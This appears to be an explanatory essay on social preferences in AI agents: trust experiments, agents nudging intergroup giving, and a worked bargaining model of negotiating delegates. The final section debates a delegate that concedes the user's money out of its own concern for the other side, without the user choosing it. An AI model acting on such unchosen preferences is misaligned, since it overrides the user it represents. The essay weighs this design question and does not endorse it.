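A description alone can affect how people treat an agent. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026), 400 US residents each received 10 tokens and could send any number to another player. The experimenter tripled whatever they sent, and the other player could return some of it. Each participant read that the other player was either a human or an AI agent, and that it wanted what was best either for the participant or for itself.

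| Description of the other player | Tokens sent to a human | Tokens sent to an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A partner that wants what is best for you | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| An opponent that wants what is best for itself | 4.85 | 3.47 |

Sending less to a selfish player is sensible, because the sender gains only if the other player returns more than a third of the tripled amount. More interestingly, people distrusted a selfish AI agent more than a selfish human. They may assume that even a selfish person will feel some obligation to give something back. The evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.04), and the 10 tokens were worth only 10 pence. Samson and Zaleskiewicz also changed the label along with the player's selfishness, calling the caring player a "partner" and the selfish one an "opponent".

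### Agents that help the other group

An agent's generosity can also affect how people treat one another. Igwe and Durrheim (2024) tested this in *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism*, with two minimal groups of four players. The groups were supposedly based on guesses at the number of dots in a picture. In each round, every player gave one token to themselves or any other player. Participants did not know that some players were programs.

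In the first experiment, 280 students played 30 rounds alongside agents that always gave to the other group. Members of the other group responded by favouring their own side less, but people in the agents' own group did not copy the agents. After adjusting for the number of possible recipients, people gave 36% less to agents in their own group than to human team-mates. They also rated those agents as less fair, at 3.10 out of 5 against 3.48 for human team-mates.

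Igwe and Durrheim conclude that people punished the agents for breaking a norm of group loyalty. But the agents never gave their own group anything, so its members may simply have had no gifts to return. Igwe and Durrheim also say the agents strengthened favouritism in their own group. The first experiment had no games without agents, so it cannot show whether favouritism rose in that group or only fell in the other.

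The second experiment added such games, with 360 students, 15 rounds and agents that predicted who would return a favour. An agent gave to an outsider who seemed likely to reciprocate, or to a member of its own group if it found no such outsider. The agents gave about 30% of their tokens to their own group. Favouritism fell over time in the games with agents but stayed high in the games without them. People no longer gave less to agents in their own group, and they rated agents as fairer and more human than the real people.

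When only one group contained agents, most of the fall in bias again came from the group that received their gifts. The agents therefore seem to have reduced bias by starting exchanges of favours between the groups, not by setting an example. The second set of agents gave some tokens to their own group and also chose outsiders more carefully, so it is unclear which change made them more acceptable.

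People might react differently when they know they are dealing with machines. *Fairness and deception in human interactions with artificial agents* models a population whose members play the ultimatum game and learn from others' success. Adding artificial agents to this population could make everyone fair, leave everyone selfish, or lead people to treat the machines fairly and one another selfishly.

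### Agents that bargain for someone

Many AI agents will act on behalf of a user, who bears the cost of their generosity. Suppose a seller would accept any price above 60 and a buyer would pay up to 100. The seller's agent cares only about the seller. The buyer's agent has w = 0.5, so its utility from a deal is:

(100 − price) + 0.5 × (price − 60) = 70 − 0.5 × price

If this agent could dictate the price, it would still choose the lowest one, 60, as a selfish agent would. Its concern also creates no extra value, because every price divides the same gain of 40 between the two sides.

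The agent's bargaining position does change. A price increase of 10 lowers its utility by only 5. Losing a deal at 80 lowers its utility by 30 instead of 20, because it also counts half of the seller's loss. It is therefore more willing to accept a higher price to save the deal. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction for such cases, is the price that maximises the product of the two agents' gains in utility. The table shows this price when both agents know each other's weights.

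| w of the buyer's agent | Highest price it would accept | Predicted price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 26.7 |
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 113.3 | 86.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 100 | 0 |

With w = 0.5, the predicted price is 100 and the buyer gains nothing from the deal. The buyer's agent would accept a price as high as 140, at which the buyer loses 40 and the seller gains 80. A spending limit of 100 would prevent that loss, but the predicted price would still be 100. A spiteful agent would earn the buyer more. If both agents had w = 0.5, the price would return to 80.

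Concern for the other side can add value when more than the price is at stake. Suppose the price is fixed and the buyer's agent can demand fast delivery, which is worth 4 to the buyer and costs the seller 10. A selfish agent demands it, but an agent that gives the seller's costs half the weight of the buyer's gains (w = 0.5) does not, because 4 − 5 is negative. Forgoing fast delivery saves 6 in total. Two selfish agents could save the same amount if they negotiated price and delivery together, since the seller would offer a discount of between 4 and 10 for slow delivery.

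### Do generous negotiators earn less?

Experiments with language models have measured how readily they concede, which is different from how much they care about the other party. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the buyer that conceded fastest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept the smallest share of the available gain, 24.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller and kept 72.6% when it reached a deal, but its 91.7% deal rate was the lowest among sellers. By contrast, OpenAI's o3 opened with very high demands but then conceded enough to close, and it achieved both a large share and a high deal rate.

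*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows how much a purely self-interested delegate can gain. The researchers trained a fairly small Qwen model to buy cheaply without losing the deal. In completed deals it kept 84% of the available gain, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4, which had no such training. If the seller would accept as little as 60 and the buyer would pay up to 100, the trained model would pay about 66 and GPT-5.4 about 82. GPT-5.4 may have paid more because it was less skilled at this task rather than more generous.

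*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that models from different providers divided the gains differently in supply chain negotiations. To test whether these differences came from habits learned in training, the researchers tripled the profit margin, reasoning that a strategic agent would bargain harder when more money was at stake. OpenAI's flagship model got a fairly stable share, while two smaller models' results shifted in the buyer's favour. But a stable share is weak evidence of habit, because the Nash bargaining solution also predicts the same share when every gain triples.

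These results suggest agents that concede quickly earn less for their users. None of the experiments gave an agent a known weight on the other side's payoff, so the results don't show how much of the loss, if any, comes from concern for others.

### Should a delegate care about the other side?

One view is that a delegate should serve only its user, within the law and without deceiving anyone. An agent with its own concern for the seller gives away the user's money without asking, when a user who wants to be generous can tell it to offer more. The harm could grow as such agents become common, because sellers would learn which models concede and raise their demands. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) warns that agents that concede too readily invite exploitation.

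The same study also gives a reason for restraint, since agents that push too hard risk rejection and mistrust. Its human participants tended to stay within limits of fairness, so a selfish delegate might behave worse than the person it represents. Charness and Rabin's subjects, when ahead, gave considerable weight to the other person's payoff. A delegate that ignored such preferences would misrepresent its user, even if it got a better price. This supports giving the agent its user's social preferences, which may differ from those its developer would choose.

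The argument for giving an agent concern for others that its user did not choose is stronger when its decisions affect people outside the negotiation. Two agents can agree on a cheap delivery route that fills a residential street with lorries, and neither user has a reason to object. The automated cars in Ingolstadt raise the same issue, because their passengers' choices delay people who cannot bargain with them. There, a small weight on others' delay reduced the average travel time, whereas a buyer's concern for the seller only moves money between them when only the price is at stake. But an owner who can choose a car's weight may set it to zero and rely on other owners to be considerate, so this benefit may depend on a rule that applies to every car.
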